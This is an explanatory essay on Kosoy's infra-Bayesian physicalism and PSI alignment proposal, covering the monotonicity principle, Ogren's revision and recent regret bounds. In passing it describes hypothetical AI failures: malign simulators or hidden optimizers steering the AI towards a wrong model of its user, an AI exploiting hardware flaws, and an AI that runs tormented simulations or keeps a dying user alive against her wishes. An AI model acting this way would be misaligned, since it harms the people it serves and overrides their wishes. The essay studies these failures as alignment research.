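An infra-Bayesian agent's goals can affect what it comes to believe, because it plans for the worst case, and its goals determine which case is worst. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance that the bus will turn up between 40% and 90%. Ana wants to catch it, so she plans as if the chance were 40%. Ben has bet that it won't come, so he plans as if the chance were 90%. Anyone who judged their beliefs by their actions would wrongly conclude that they disagreed.

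If the condition is necessary, the argument may be circular. The AI starts with no goals of its own and takes them from whichever user it finds. The theorem would then guarantee that the AI ends up with Ana's utility function only if it does end up with hers, and wouldn't apply if it ended up with the simulators' instead. Kosoy acknowledged that this could make the argument "a useless tautology".

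She also saw a possible way out, by loose analogy with programs called FairBots. A FairBot plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they find the proofs and cooperate. Perhaps the circular dependence between the AI's goals and its beliefs also has a good outcome, but Kosoy didn't argue that it does. The 2023 version of the conjecture omits the condition, with no explanation of why it is no longer needed.

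### What the conjecture would add to a proof of alignment

Kosoy wants the conjecture for a larger proof, that PSI meets her definition of alignment in terms of the user's own beliefs, which she calls Criterion A. In symbols, the AI's policy π should come close to maximizing

E_B[U | π],

where U is Ana's utility function and B stands for her beliefs.

The criterion can fail in two ways. An AI with the wrong U pursues the wrong goals. Kosoy calls getting U right "axiological alignment", which is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. An AI with the right U can still go wrong if its beliefs start out too far from Ana's, because it may settle on a hypothesis she would never have endorsed, such as one involving simulators. Kosoy's term for avoiding this second failure is "epistemic alignment". It implies inner alignment, by which she means that the AI's learning doesn't produce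 models that are themselves hostile agents.

The agreement conjecture would supply the epistemic part. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that PSI is the only protocol Kosoy knows of that has "a story for robust inner alignment", and most of that story rests on the conjecture. Inferring U correctly is a separate problem, and solving it depends on whether the theory behind ADAM succeeds.

Even if the conjecture were proved, the AI's prior, which engineers choose, would still differ from Ana's, which nobody chose. Kosoy expects the difference to be comparable to that between two programming languages used to measure simplicity. Suppose the AI's prior favours some false hypothesis by 20 bits more than Ana's does, a factor of about a million. If each observation provides one bit of evidence against the hypothesis, 20 observations cancel that advantage, and the AI can safely wait for them if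 every mistake is reversible.

In real life, some mistakes can't be undone. If the AI's third decision is whether to hand control to a program that some imagined simulators prefer, the other 17 observations will come too late to inform it. Kosoy thinks this matters, "but perhaps not critically", and suggests that PSI may have to make more use of the prior it infers from Ana's behaviour. The conjecture also covers only IBP agents, so it applies to Ana only if a theory of physicalist agents correctly describes humans.

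## Whether human values fit the theory's value functions

People want some things not to happen, and the original 2021 version of IBP has trouble with such wishes. For example, suppose Ana wants her son to be happy and also wants nobody to be tortured. An AI built on that version can act on the first wish but not the second.

### Why an extra computation could never count as a loss

In the loss function L(y, α), a smaller α means that physics settles more outputs, so more programs run. The monotonicity principle requires that

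L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′) whenever α is a subset of α′.

Running more programs can therefore lower the loss or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. Kosoy's explanation to Filan has three steps:

1. A finer description of the universe could always reveal programs that a coarser one doesn't show.
2. The original bridge transform therefore never rules out that a program runs.
3. The AI plans for the worst case that its uncertainty allows. If it wants a program not to run, the worst case is always that the program runs, and nothing the AI does can change this.

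An engineer could still write down a loss function that breaks the rule, but this would achieve nothing. Kosoy and Appel proved that its worst-case expected loss always equals that of another function,

L_max(y, α) = the largest L(y, β) over all subsets β of α that contain y,

which obeys the rule.

### A patient in a simulation

Suppose Ana has arthritis and asks her AI for a better painkiller. The AI can test drugs on a rough statistical model, or it can simulate a patient in agony in so much detail that, under IBP, someone really is in agony. The patient's program is S. Only the simulation would lead to a drug that lets Ana walk without pain, and W is Ana's program while she walks that way. Ana's loss is 100 if S runs, plus 1 if W doesn't run.

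| Plan | Worst case the AI can't rule out | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rough model | S runs somewhere anyway, and W doesn't run | 101 |
| Detailed simulation | S and W both run | 100 |

The AI runs the simulation. It would do the same even if Ana put the loss from S at a million, because that loss appears in both rows and cancels out.

The AI can still care which experiences people have. Kosoy's example is an agent that can experience only a red room or a green room. The agent may prefer either room to the other by any amount, but it can't rank any outcome below experiencing neither room or above experiencing both. Ana's AI could likewise prefer simulating a comfortable patient to simulating one in agony, but it could not prefer simulating nobody to simulating either. By the same logic, destroying the whole universe is always the worst possible outcome, and creating an extra, disconnected world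 never makes things worse.

### How much harm the principle would do

Kosoy and Appel thought that an AI with this defect would probably still do nearly what its user wanted, but they identified two kinds of situation in which it might go wrong. In one, the AI has to choose between destroying everything and an even worse future, which suggests that something has already gone terribly wrong. In the other, the AI creates several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. An AI usually has no reason to do this, but one that serves several users might give each one a world. Alice's world could then contain things that Bob considers atrocities, and the AI wouldn't count them against the plan. Kosoy and Appel warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

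The painkiller is one such failure. Kosoy has also argued that an AI would create little suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness instead. This argument holds when suffering and happiness compete for resources, but here the suffering helps produce something Ana values. A powerful AI that ran millions of detailed simulations could face this choice often.

Kosoy and Appel also considered whether people might obey the principle after all. People have no experience of being dead, so they can't be certain that nothing follows death. Someone who would rather die than suffer might be giving some probability to a bearable afterlife. A commenter on their article suggested instead that evolution made people so determined to avoid certain kinds of suffering that a preference for not existing arose as a side effect. Either account might explain how Ana came to have her preference,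 but neither gives her a reason to abandon it. In 2022, Kosoy said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi argues in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself, not just from physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent behaves as if a malevolent deity called Murphy arranged everything as badly as the laws of the universe permit. Matolcsi adds one moral assumption, that the badness of torturing n identical copies of a person grows more slowly than n. For example, a simulated torture doesn't seem twice as bad if the computer runs every step twice to check it.

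Suppose the agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent knows nothing about the insides of quarks, so it assumes they already contain enormous numbers of copies of this torture, and one more copy adds almost nothing. It doesn't assume that quarks also contain ice creams, because those would be good.

For example, suppose the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, the first torture is a million times as bad as the ice cream is good, and the agent assumes 10^20 hidden copies. The extra torture then adds about

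10^6 × 1/(2 × 10^10) = 0.00005

times the value of the ice cream, so the agent accepts the trade.

Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows any computation to be running somewhere, as it does in IBP. She and Appel had built this in because it makes hypotheses behave well when the description of physics becomes finer. She conjectured that this matters for learning but didn't know whether it was necessary.

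Her reply shows that infra-Bayesianism alone doesn't force the trade, since a hypothesis could include a law that rules out hidden tortures. But the agent would need a reason to believe in such a law. In the same discussion, Matolcsi pointed out that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't think everything is terrible, because it can see that the chair in its room isn't broken. But it can't inspect the whole universe to confirm that a certain program isn't running.

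Another commenter wanted to change what counts as the worst case. On a test with five options per question, guessing at random scores 20%, so someone who deliberately picks wrong answers would do better by guessing. Random damage to a torture chamber would probably improve things too, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent expects disorder to make things worse. The commenter proposed giving a thoroughly randomized world a utility of zero and having Murphy pull every outcome towards zero, from above or below. Nobody has worked out how this would affect the theory's proofs.

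### One copy or a million

Ana may also care how many times a program runs, but the theory's loss can't depend on that. The set α records whether physics settles a program's output, not how many machines settle it. One run and a million identical runs therefore give the same α and the same loss.

Kosoy doesn't think the number of copies is well defined. She described to Filan an AI running on two servers in different rooms, which we would probably call two copies. If we move the servers next to each other, there still seem to be two. But we could replace them with a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to catch errors caused by cosmic rays. It is hard to say where two copies become one, or why a computer with thicker wires shouldn't count as more than one copy.

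The rule affects only exact duplicates. Ten thousand children in a famine have different memories and see different things, so they are different programs, and L can count every one. But suppose a company is running a thousand identical simulations of somebody's worst day and offers to stop all but one for a small fee. If Ana would pay, no loss function in IBP can represent her reason for paying.

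Soto granted that Kosoy might be right about copies but objected that users will keep many of their ordinary intuitions about copies. These intuitions would conflict with PreDCA's design and could introduce errors into the utility function it infers. Ideally, the theory would handle these intuitions as well as future humanity would after long reflection, but Soto wasn't confident that it had the right tools.

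Kosoy has separately argued that an agent's beliefs don't have to depend on one method of counting. In her example, a robot in state A moves to state B, and each robot in state B then becomes two robots, one in A and one in B. Starting from one robot in A, half of the robots remember the sequence A, B, B after two steps. After three steps, two thirds have memories that begin this way. A robot that thinks of itself as a random member of the population would have to change its mind about its own past without learning anything new about it. Kosoy says an infra-Bayesian agent can cope with such shifts under any fixed way of weighting the robots. This helps the AI decide what to believe, but Soto asked what Ana values.

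How we count duplicate lives could matter a great deal in a universe full of simulated people. One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that an AI that gave little value to duplicates would first create the best possible lives, then slightly less good ones, and so on. Matolcsi preferred this to endless copies of one ideal life, but thought it might still involve torturing some people so that others could have new kinds of good experience.

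### Three ways to model the user

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy set out three ways to deal with the mismatch between Ana and an IBP agent.

The first is to treat Ana as a physicalist agent too. The AI would infer her goals with a physicalist version of ADAM and pursue them as an IBP agent. Under the original theory, this requires explaining why people would accept the monotonicity principle after enough reflection, and Kosoy said every explanation she could imagine involved "biting bullets". The alternative was to rebuild IBP without the principle.

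The second is to treat Ana as a Cartesian agent and build the AI around her point of view. Kosoy calls such an AI "transcartesian" because it gives another agent, rather than itself, a privileged place in the universe. This could avoid the monotonicity principle, but it requires a new theory, and Kosoy had only an early sketch of one. The AI might also have some of the oddities that IBP was designed to remove, such as taking seriously the idea that physics changes whenever Ana shuts her eyes. The agreement conjecture wouldn't cover this AI either.

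The third is to treat Ana as a Cartesian agent but keep the AI as an IBP agent, and translate her goals into a loss over computations. Kosoy and Appel had already given a formula for this:

L_phys(y, α) = min over h of [ max over d of L(d) ].

Here h ranges over the histories that the universe actually runs for Ana, d ranges over the complete lives that could follow from h, and L(d) is her loss for the life d. If her program stops early, the formula uses the loss of the worst life that could have followed. If the universe runs several versions of Ana with different histories, the formula counts only the best-off one.

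Suppose Ana is terminally ill. She assigns a loss of 0.6 to a peaceful death, 0.9 to months of pain before death, and 1 to the worst life she can imagine. The translation gives a peaceful death a loss of 1 because her program no longer runs afterward. If the painful months still have a loss of 0.9, the AI keeps her alive against her wishes. If the AI also runs a happier version of Ana with a loss of 0.2, the total loss is 0.2 whatever happens to the dying Ana.

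Kosoy acknowledged that such an AI wouldn't truly share Ana's goals, because it would ignore her wish for certain computations not to run. She thought the difference might not matter much, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run those computations. This is plausible for torture that serves no purpose, but much less so for the painkiller or Ana's last months.

### Ogren's version without monotonicity

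Kosoy later outlined a way to rebuild IBP without the monotonicity principle. Marcus Ogren presented it with proofs in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and credits her with the mathematics. Kosoy called the proposed solution "potentially very important" because monotonicity had been by far the biggest problem with IBP, and therefore with PSI.

Ogren changes two definitions. The new theory leaves out physical states and defines a "computationalist hypothesis" directly as a belief about pairs (y, α). Its two conditions closely follow those of the original bridge transform:

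- The true assignment y has to belong to α.
- If we relabel y in any way and delete the cases that fall outside α, what remains must still belong to the hypothesis.

The second condition prevents an AI from being certain of a program's output under a hypothesis in which the program never runs. For example, a hypothesis in which nothing computes 7 × 9 must allow answers other than 63.

For example, with a single program that returns 0 or 1, a hypothesis may now allow only the pairs (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}). In both pairs, physics doesn't determine the output, so the program definitely doesn't run. The original theory would also have required the pairs (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), in which the program does run.

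Ogren's other change is the conservative bridge transform, which turns a belief about physics into one of these hypotheses. It keeps only the beliefs from the original transform's output in which physics leaves as much open as possible, then adds whatever the second condition requires.

The lamps from the discussion of the original transform illustrate the difference. The faulty one copies the program's output 70% of the time.

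| Lamp | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | The program runs | The program runs |
| Unplugged | The program may or may not run | The program doesn't run |
| Faulty | It runs with a probability of 70% to 100% | It runs with a probability of 70% |

The AI can now respect Ana's wishes about the simulated patient. If it uses the rough model and nothing else in the universe runs S, the loss is 1, compared with 100 for the simulation. Even if the AI gives a 10% probability to hypotheses in which S runs anyway, the expected loss of the rough model is 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 1 = 11, which is still below 100, so the AI chooses the rough model.

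Ogren also proves that a mixture of the new hypotheses is itself a valid hypothesis, which matters because the AI has to average over many. The beliefs that several hypotheses have in common also form a valid hypothesis. The conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, and applying it to one of them changes nothing. Ogren considers these properties weak evidence that the definition is natural. The revised theory also allows more kinds of selfish goal, so an agent with several versions of itself can care about more than the best-off one.

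### What the revision gives up

Kosoy and Appel had considered a very similar fix in 2021. They described it as an easy way to escape the principle, but worried that it would damage the theory's ability to learn. When the AI knows nothing about how a program relates to physics, the conservative transform returns the answer that the program isn't running. That answer reverses if the AI then learns the program's output.

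A finer description of physics can cause a similar reversal. Suppose a hypothesis describes a hospital only by which beds are occupied, and bed occupancy doesn't depend on how much pain the patients feel. With the original transform, the AI would allow that someone might be in pain, but with the conservative one it would conclude that no one is, until it switched to a hypothesis that included the patients' nerves. The AI could therefore overlook suffering because its model of the world was too crude.

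Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a real limit on learning. An AI can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't. If Kosoy is right, Ana's wish to prevent hidden suffering will influence the AI, but how much will depend heavily on the prior its engineers chose.

The AI may also become too cautious. Researchers use the word "mindcrime" for harm to people who exist only inside a computation, such as the patient in the painkiller simulation. Ogren expects a physicalist AI that dislikes such harm to rely on rough models where it can. But this dislike could also stop it from running experiments it needs to learn. Ogren suggests that the AI might have to disregard mindcrime on a single trusted computer. If the AI could run the painkiller simulation on that computer, the exemption would permit the harm Ana wanted to prevent.

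### What PreDCA would still need

The revision makes Kosoy's first option more attractive, because the AI could treat Ana as a physicalist agent without assuming that she accepts monotonicity. But researchers still have to define an agency measure for physicalist agents on the new foundation and show that it recovers goals like Ana's. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap in IBP. To fill it, researchers need to define regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible, then prove that an agent can keep its regret low.

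The choice of transform also needs a firmer basis. Ogren proposes looking for a list of reasonable properties that only one transform satisfies, which might support the conservative version or lead to a better one. The earlier work on quantum mechanics is the closest thing to a test on real physics, but several of its proofs used monotonicity, so someone has to redo the analysis before it can count in favour of the new theory. By May 2026, Ogren had posted no follow-up on the Alignment Forum website.

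Soto's objection about copies would still apply to a complete version of the new theory, because the loss still depends only on y and α. If Ana would pay to stop 999 of the thousand identical simulations, the AI would have to attribute her choice to a mistake or to some other goal.

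## What a working system would require

Even a complete theory of Ana's values would only define the policy that the AI should follow. The AI would still have to find that policy, or one nearly as good, on real hardware in a reasonable time. Kosoy's specification leaves this to a learning algorithm that nobody has designed yet.

### What a computer can't calculate

Some quantities in the definition are uncomputable, meaning no program can work them out, however long it runs. These include description complexity and the exact weights in a simplicity prior over all programs.

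Some of the required calculations are computable but enormous. To check a belief against the bridge transform's relabelling condition, the AI has to consider every function from Γ to Γ. With three programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has 8 elements, so there are 8^8 such functions, or about 17 million. With ten programs, the number of functions has more than 3,000 digits.

A whole person's policy is just as unwieldy. Suppose that each day Ana hears either good or bad news and then chooses between two actions. Over 20 days, her policy has to specify an action for each of about 2.1 million possible sequences of news, and computing the agency score means comparing her policy with all 2^2,097,150 policies she could have had.

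An algorithm may not have to go through these cases one by one. We can add up the numbers from 1 to a million without doing a million additions, because the problem has a structure that allows a shortcut. Kosoy is looking for structure of this kind in the AI's hypotheses.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that limiting each program's running time usually makes the ideal agent computable but still far too slow. Fast methods exist for small Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. But a world of just 100 objects, each with two possible states, has 2^100 (about 10^30) states. These methods also tend not to favor simple hypotheses.

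They also assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. Real environments contain traps, which are irreversible changes such as falling off a cliff. With traps, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. This is true even if the agent is considering only a few small, fully predictable environments.

### A simplicity prior that a computer could use

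Kosoy wants to replace the ideal prior with the "frugal universal prior" that ADAM also needs. For each hypothesis in this prior, a computer would have to be able to find a nearly optimal plan in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the hypothesis's description and of the agent's history. If the work grows with the square of the description's length, doubling that length quadruples the work, whereas with exponential growth a single extra bit could double it.

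One candidate is a language for describing environments called compositional polytope-MDPs. It has two ways of building a large environment out of small ones. The first combines parts that don't affect each other, so a hundred independent objects need a hundred two-state models instead of one model with 10^30 states. The second arranges tasks by timescale, as when Ana plans her week first and then each day. A computer can find the best policy in polynomial time for any environment the language can describe. However, many parts of the real world do affect each other, and Kosoy listed further operations and regret bounds for the language as work still to do.

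Kosoy has also considered string machines, which build computing devices out of diagrams, and a logic whose statements can express Knightian uncertainty. In a later review of her overview, she wrote that the problem was "still very much open". *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists finding a prior of this kind among new questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work, though it cites her candidates as examples.

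### What a regret bound promises

A tractable prior would be of little use without a guarantee that the AI learns from experience. In learning theory, this guarantee is usually a regret bound, which is a proved limit on how large an agent's regret can be after T rounds. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent could have expected if it had known the truth from the start and the reward it gets.

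If regret over T rounds grows like √T, the agent might lose 100 points over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 points over a million. Its average loss per round drops from 0.01 to 0.001, so it is learning. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent may keep losing the same amount per round forever.

Traps can make a useful bound impossible. Suppose there are two doors, one leading to permanent happiness and the other to permanent misery, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does, its first move may be an irreversible mistake. One of Kosoy's proposals is to start the agent with some actions that people already know are safe. It can use them to discover other safe actions, and we would then compare it with the best policy it could have discovered safely.

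The usual bounds also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent can't consider every possible environment, let alone treat them all as equally likely.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For Ana's commute, a hypothesis might be that the bus comes at least 40% of the time, without specifying anything more. The best guaranteed result is then 5 points a trip, from cycling. If the bus actually comes at least 80% of the time, and that is also one of the agent's hypotheses, the guarantee rises to 8. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis has to approach 8 points a trip, so planning for the worst case doesn't stop it from learning that the bus is reliable.

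### When the search itself goes wrong

Kosoy's original case for PreDCA relied on the AI keeping two processes separate, learning hypotheses about the world and calculating a policy from them. She suspected that the calculation couldn't create a hostile optimizer because it involves no learning, so any such optimizer would have to be inside a hypothesis. It would then resemble the malign simulators that PreDCA already guards against. She noted that modern systems often blur the line between learning and calculating, and suggested treating anything learned along the way as part of the hypothesis.

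Soto objected that an optimizer could also arise in the process that updates the hypotheses. A brute-force search through every hypothesis is too simple to contain one, but a practical AI would need elaborate shortcuts, and an optimizer could form partly or wholly within them. It might then steer the AI towards a model of Ana that is wrong in some small but important way.

A commenter on Soto's summary of PreDCA raised the same problem for the search for a good policy. Soto first replied that an imperfect search would just make the AI less capable by adding random noise to its plans. The commenter answered that the search would also favour any process that was good at surviving it, so the errors might not be random, and Soto agreed.

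Kosoy rejected the premise that the AI would use makeshift shortcuts. She said its algorithm would converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability "as a mathematical fact", which researchers would have proved or at least conjectured. She pointed out that support vector machines, a standard method for sorting data into classes, have similar guarantees, as do some learning algorithms for small Markov decision processes.

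This satisfied Soto, who hadn't realized how much of the proposal depended on such guarantees. The commenter thought it assumed away the hard part, since PreDCA would then rely on a future theory to prevent most hostile optimizers and would itself deal only with simulators. Soto was also somewhat disappointed and said that we should be suspicious of optimism while the central piece is missing.

The critics are right that engineers couldn't make an arbitrary powerful optimizer safe just by giving it PreDCA's goal. But Kosoy is right that the danger isn't inevitable, because if an algorithm provably settles on the correct hypothesis, no process inside it can keep it on a wrong one.

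The theorem would also have to establish how quickly the algorithm converges, because an algorithm that is right after a trillion steps could still do irreversible harm in the first thousand. A theorem about the algorithm's conclusions wouldn't cover a computation that affects the world in some other way, such as by exploiting a flaw in the computer it runs on. Kosoy hopes to handle this by making the hardware more secure and choosing a prior under which most programs are harmless to run. The prior would have to keep the AI from running programs recklessly without making it too cautious to run them.

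### What researchers have proved so far

The strongest recent results are about learning with incomplete hypotheses. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, observes an outcome and collects a reward. Each of the agent's models gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes for every action. The outcome can follow any distribution in the set, and which one it follows can change in response to what the agent has done.

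The learning algorithm works like a betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions stray too far from what that model allows, and another bettor profits when the market is too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A true model's bettor can't keep profiting, because its wealth can't exceed that total, so the market's errors have to stay small.

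For a finite number of models n, Appel and Kosoy prove that the total prediction error, measured against a true model, is at most

ln(2n/δ)

with probability 1 − δ. The error in any one round is between 0 and 1. With 1,000 models and δ = 1%, the total is at most about 12, however many rounds there are. With 2^100 models it is still only about 75. But the algorithm has to keep track of every bettor, and no computer could update 10^30 of them each round. So a modest amount of data can be enough to learn from even when the calculation is hopeless, which is why Kosoy needs a frugal prior as well as a regret bound.

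The article also gives a test for which problems are learnable. The test uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while it still can't tell the remaining models apart. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as predictions improve, and good enough predictions are possible, regret grows more slowly than T. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve a regret bound like √T or even T^0.99.

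For robust Markov decision processes, where nature chooses among several possible transitions, they obtain a bound of roughly

H√(S³AT),

with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. An earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so the new one is better in the long run. It grows faster with the number of states, though. If we ignore constants and logarithms and put the rewards on the same scale, the new bound becomes the smaller one after about S⁷A episodes, or 20 million for 10 states and 2 actions. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret here.

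*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction alone, without actions or probabilities. A learner might watch a car and list every place it could be a moment later. Physics limits how far the car can go, but the driver decides whether it moves. A prediction is correct if it includes what happens and nothing that the true rule forbids.

Kosoy proves that every class of rules falls into one of three groups, depending on whether the number of mistakes the best learner makes over N rounds is bounded, about √N (up to logarithmic factors), or proportional to N. In ordinary online learning, a learner given a class of 1,000 rules never has to make more than about 10 mistakes, because it can roughly halve the remaining options after each one. Ambiguous rules can raise that number to 999. For these results, Kosoy assumes that there are finitely many possible outcomes and that one of the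 rules is exactly true. Kosoy regards the work as a preliminary step towards frugal languages.

Researchers have also started to write infra-Bayesian agents as code. The first proof of concept is in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One machine pays out 70% of the time and the other pays out 30% of the time, but in risky worlds the agent occasionally loses 1,000 points when it plays the better machine.

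Nearly all the worlds in the main test were risky. An ordinary Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe had a median regret of about 610, while the infra-Bayesian agent's was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, so the advantage came from not having to guess the prior. Caution made the infra-Bayesian agent do worse in mostly safe worlds, where its median regret was 39.6 and the Bayesian agent's was 0.4. The software handles only small sets of hypotheses and decisions in which the state doesn't change, and Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time.

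These learners are far from being able to find Ana. In each study, the researchers specify what counts as a reward or a correct answer, whereas PSI has to infer that from a person. None of the learners searches for running programs, scores agents or identifies who switched it on.

### Learning about computations first

Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning that is closer to what PSI needs, because it applies to IBP agents. It divides the AI into three parts: a simulator that runs computations, a learner that decides which ones to run, and a controller that later acts in the outside world using a program the learner has written.

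During training, the learner sees only the simulator's results. Trial and error in the physical world can lead into traps, but the AI can usually rerun a computation without harm. Learning what programs return also helps it plan, since it can simulate the outcomes of different policies in the universes it considers possible. For example, Ana's AI could simulate thousands of house moves before signing anything.

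The definition requires the AI's regret to shrink towards zero as its training time increases. Regret here is the gap between the AI's performance and that of the best program the learner could have given the controller, judged under the true hypothesis about what computations return. Kosoy expects how fast regret shrinks to depend on how complex that hypothesis is and how much computing it takes to test it. She hasn't given an algorithm that meets this requirement.

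To make unlimited experiments possible, the definition ignores the side effects of running computations on the simulator, including any harm to people inside the simulations. Ogren suggested a similar exemption for a trusted computer.

In the same set of notes, Kosoy renamed IBP "formal computational realism" and PSI "computational superimitation". Later work may appear under those names.

### From an informal model to a built system

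*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes how PSI might develop from the informal model of 2023. Kosoy would first turn at least part of that model into a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions. The earliest version might require only that the calculations be computable, or not even that. Later versions would limit memory and then time, until the work grew only polynomially with the length of a hypothesis.

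The next step would be a semi-realistic model. Kosoy wants this to be a system that people could conceivably build in a utopian scenario, such as one where all other work on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years. Researchers would also need answers from outside computer science, including brain science, before anyone built the actual system.

PSI is still at the informal stage. The 2025 theorems belong to the general theory of agents, which Kosoy wants to advance much further before she gives PSI priority. In 2023 she wrote that progress had been good for the hours invested but that most of the work remained. In an undated funding request, she listed herself and Appel as the whole team, reported spending about $400,000 over the previous year, and asked for money to hire a third researcher. The request raised nothing on the site where she posted it.

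### Whether language-model agents could fit

Kosoy leaves open whether a finished system would resemble today's AI. She thinks deep learning algorithms, including the transformers behind language models, may already learn according to something like the frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of why they work might provide some of the missing guarantees. She gives this research lower priority because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable before anyone knows how to align it.

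If asked, a language-model agent could go through the steps of PSI in words, naming the person who started it, guessing her values and proposing a plan. But its actions would come from whatever its training had produced, and no theorem would connect them to Ana's utility function. To use PSI as specified, engineers would need a system that provably approximates the whole calculation, from the hypotheses about physics and programs to the final choice of policy. Kosoy would accept an implementation that only loosely followed the formal model if the theory allowed a convincing argument that the differences didn't matter.

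Today's agents do run code and call other models while they work, much as the "metacognitive" agents in her theory run programs and learn from the results. AISI asks whether researchers can formalize agents with such an internal channel, find an efficient way for them to learn from it, and prove a bound on their performance. It says it knows of no prior work on this question either.

In a mostly critical 2023 review of infra-Bayesianism, Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AIs would be close to any such ideal. Matolcsi could easily imagine an AI that threatened the world without being very coherent, and pointed out that real agents would at best approximate infra-Bayesian ones. Kosoy guesses that the ideal would still help us understand the approximations. Physicists learn about real engines from ideal ones, but they can measure how far a real engine falls short. Nobody has a comparable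 way to measure how far a language model is from an infra-Bayesian agent.

Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, thinks other researchers might adopt individual parts of PSI, or learn from it about dangers such as malign simulators, without building the whole system. Ogren considers this much less valuable than a provably aligned AI but far more likely.
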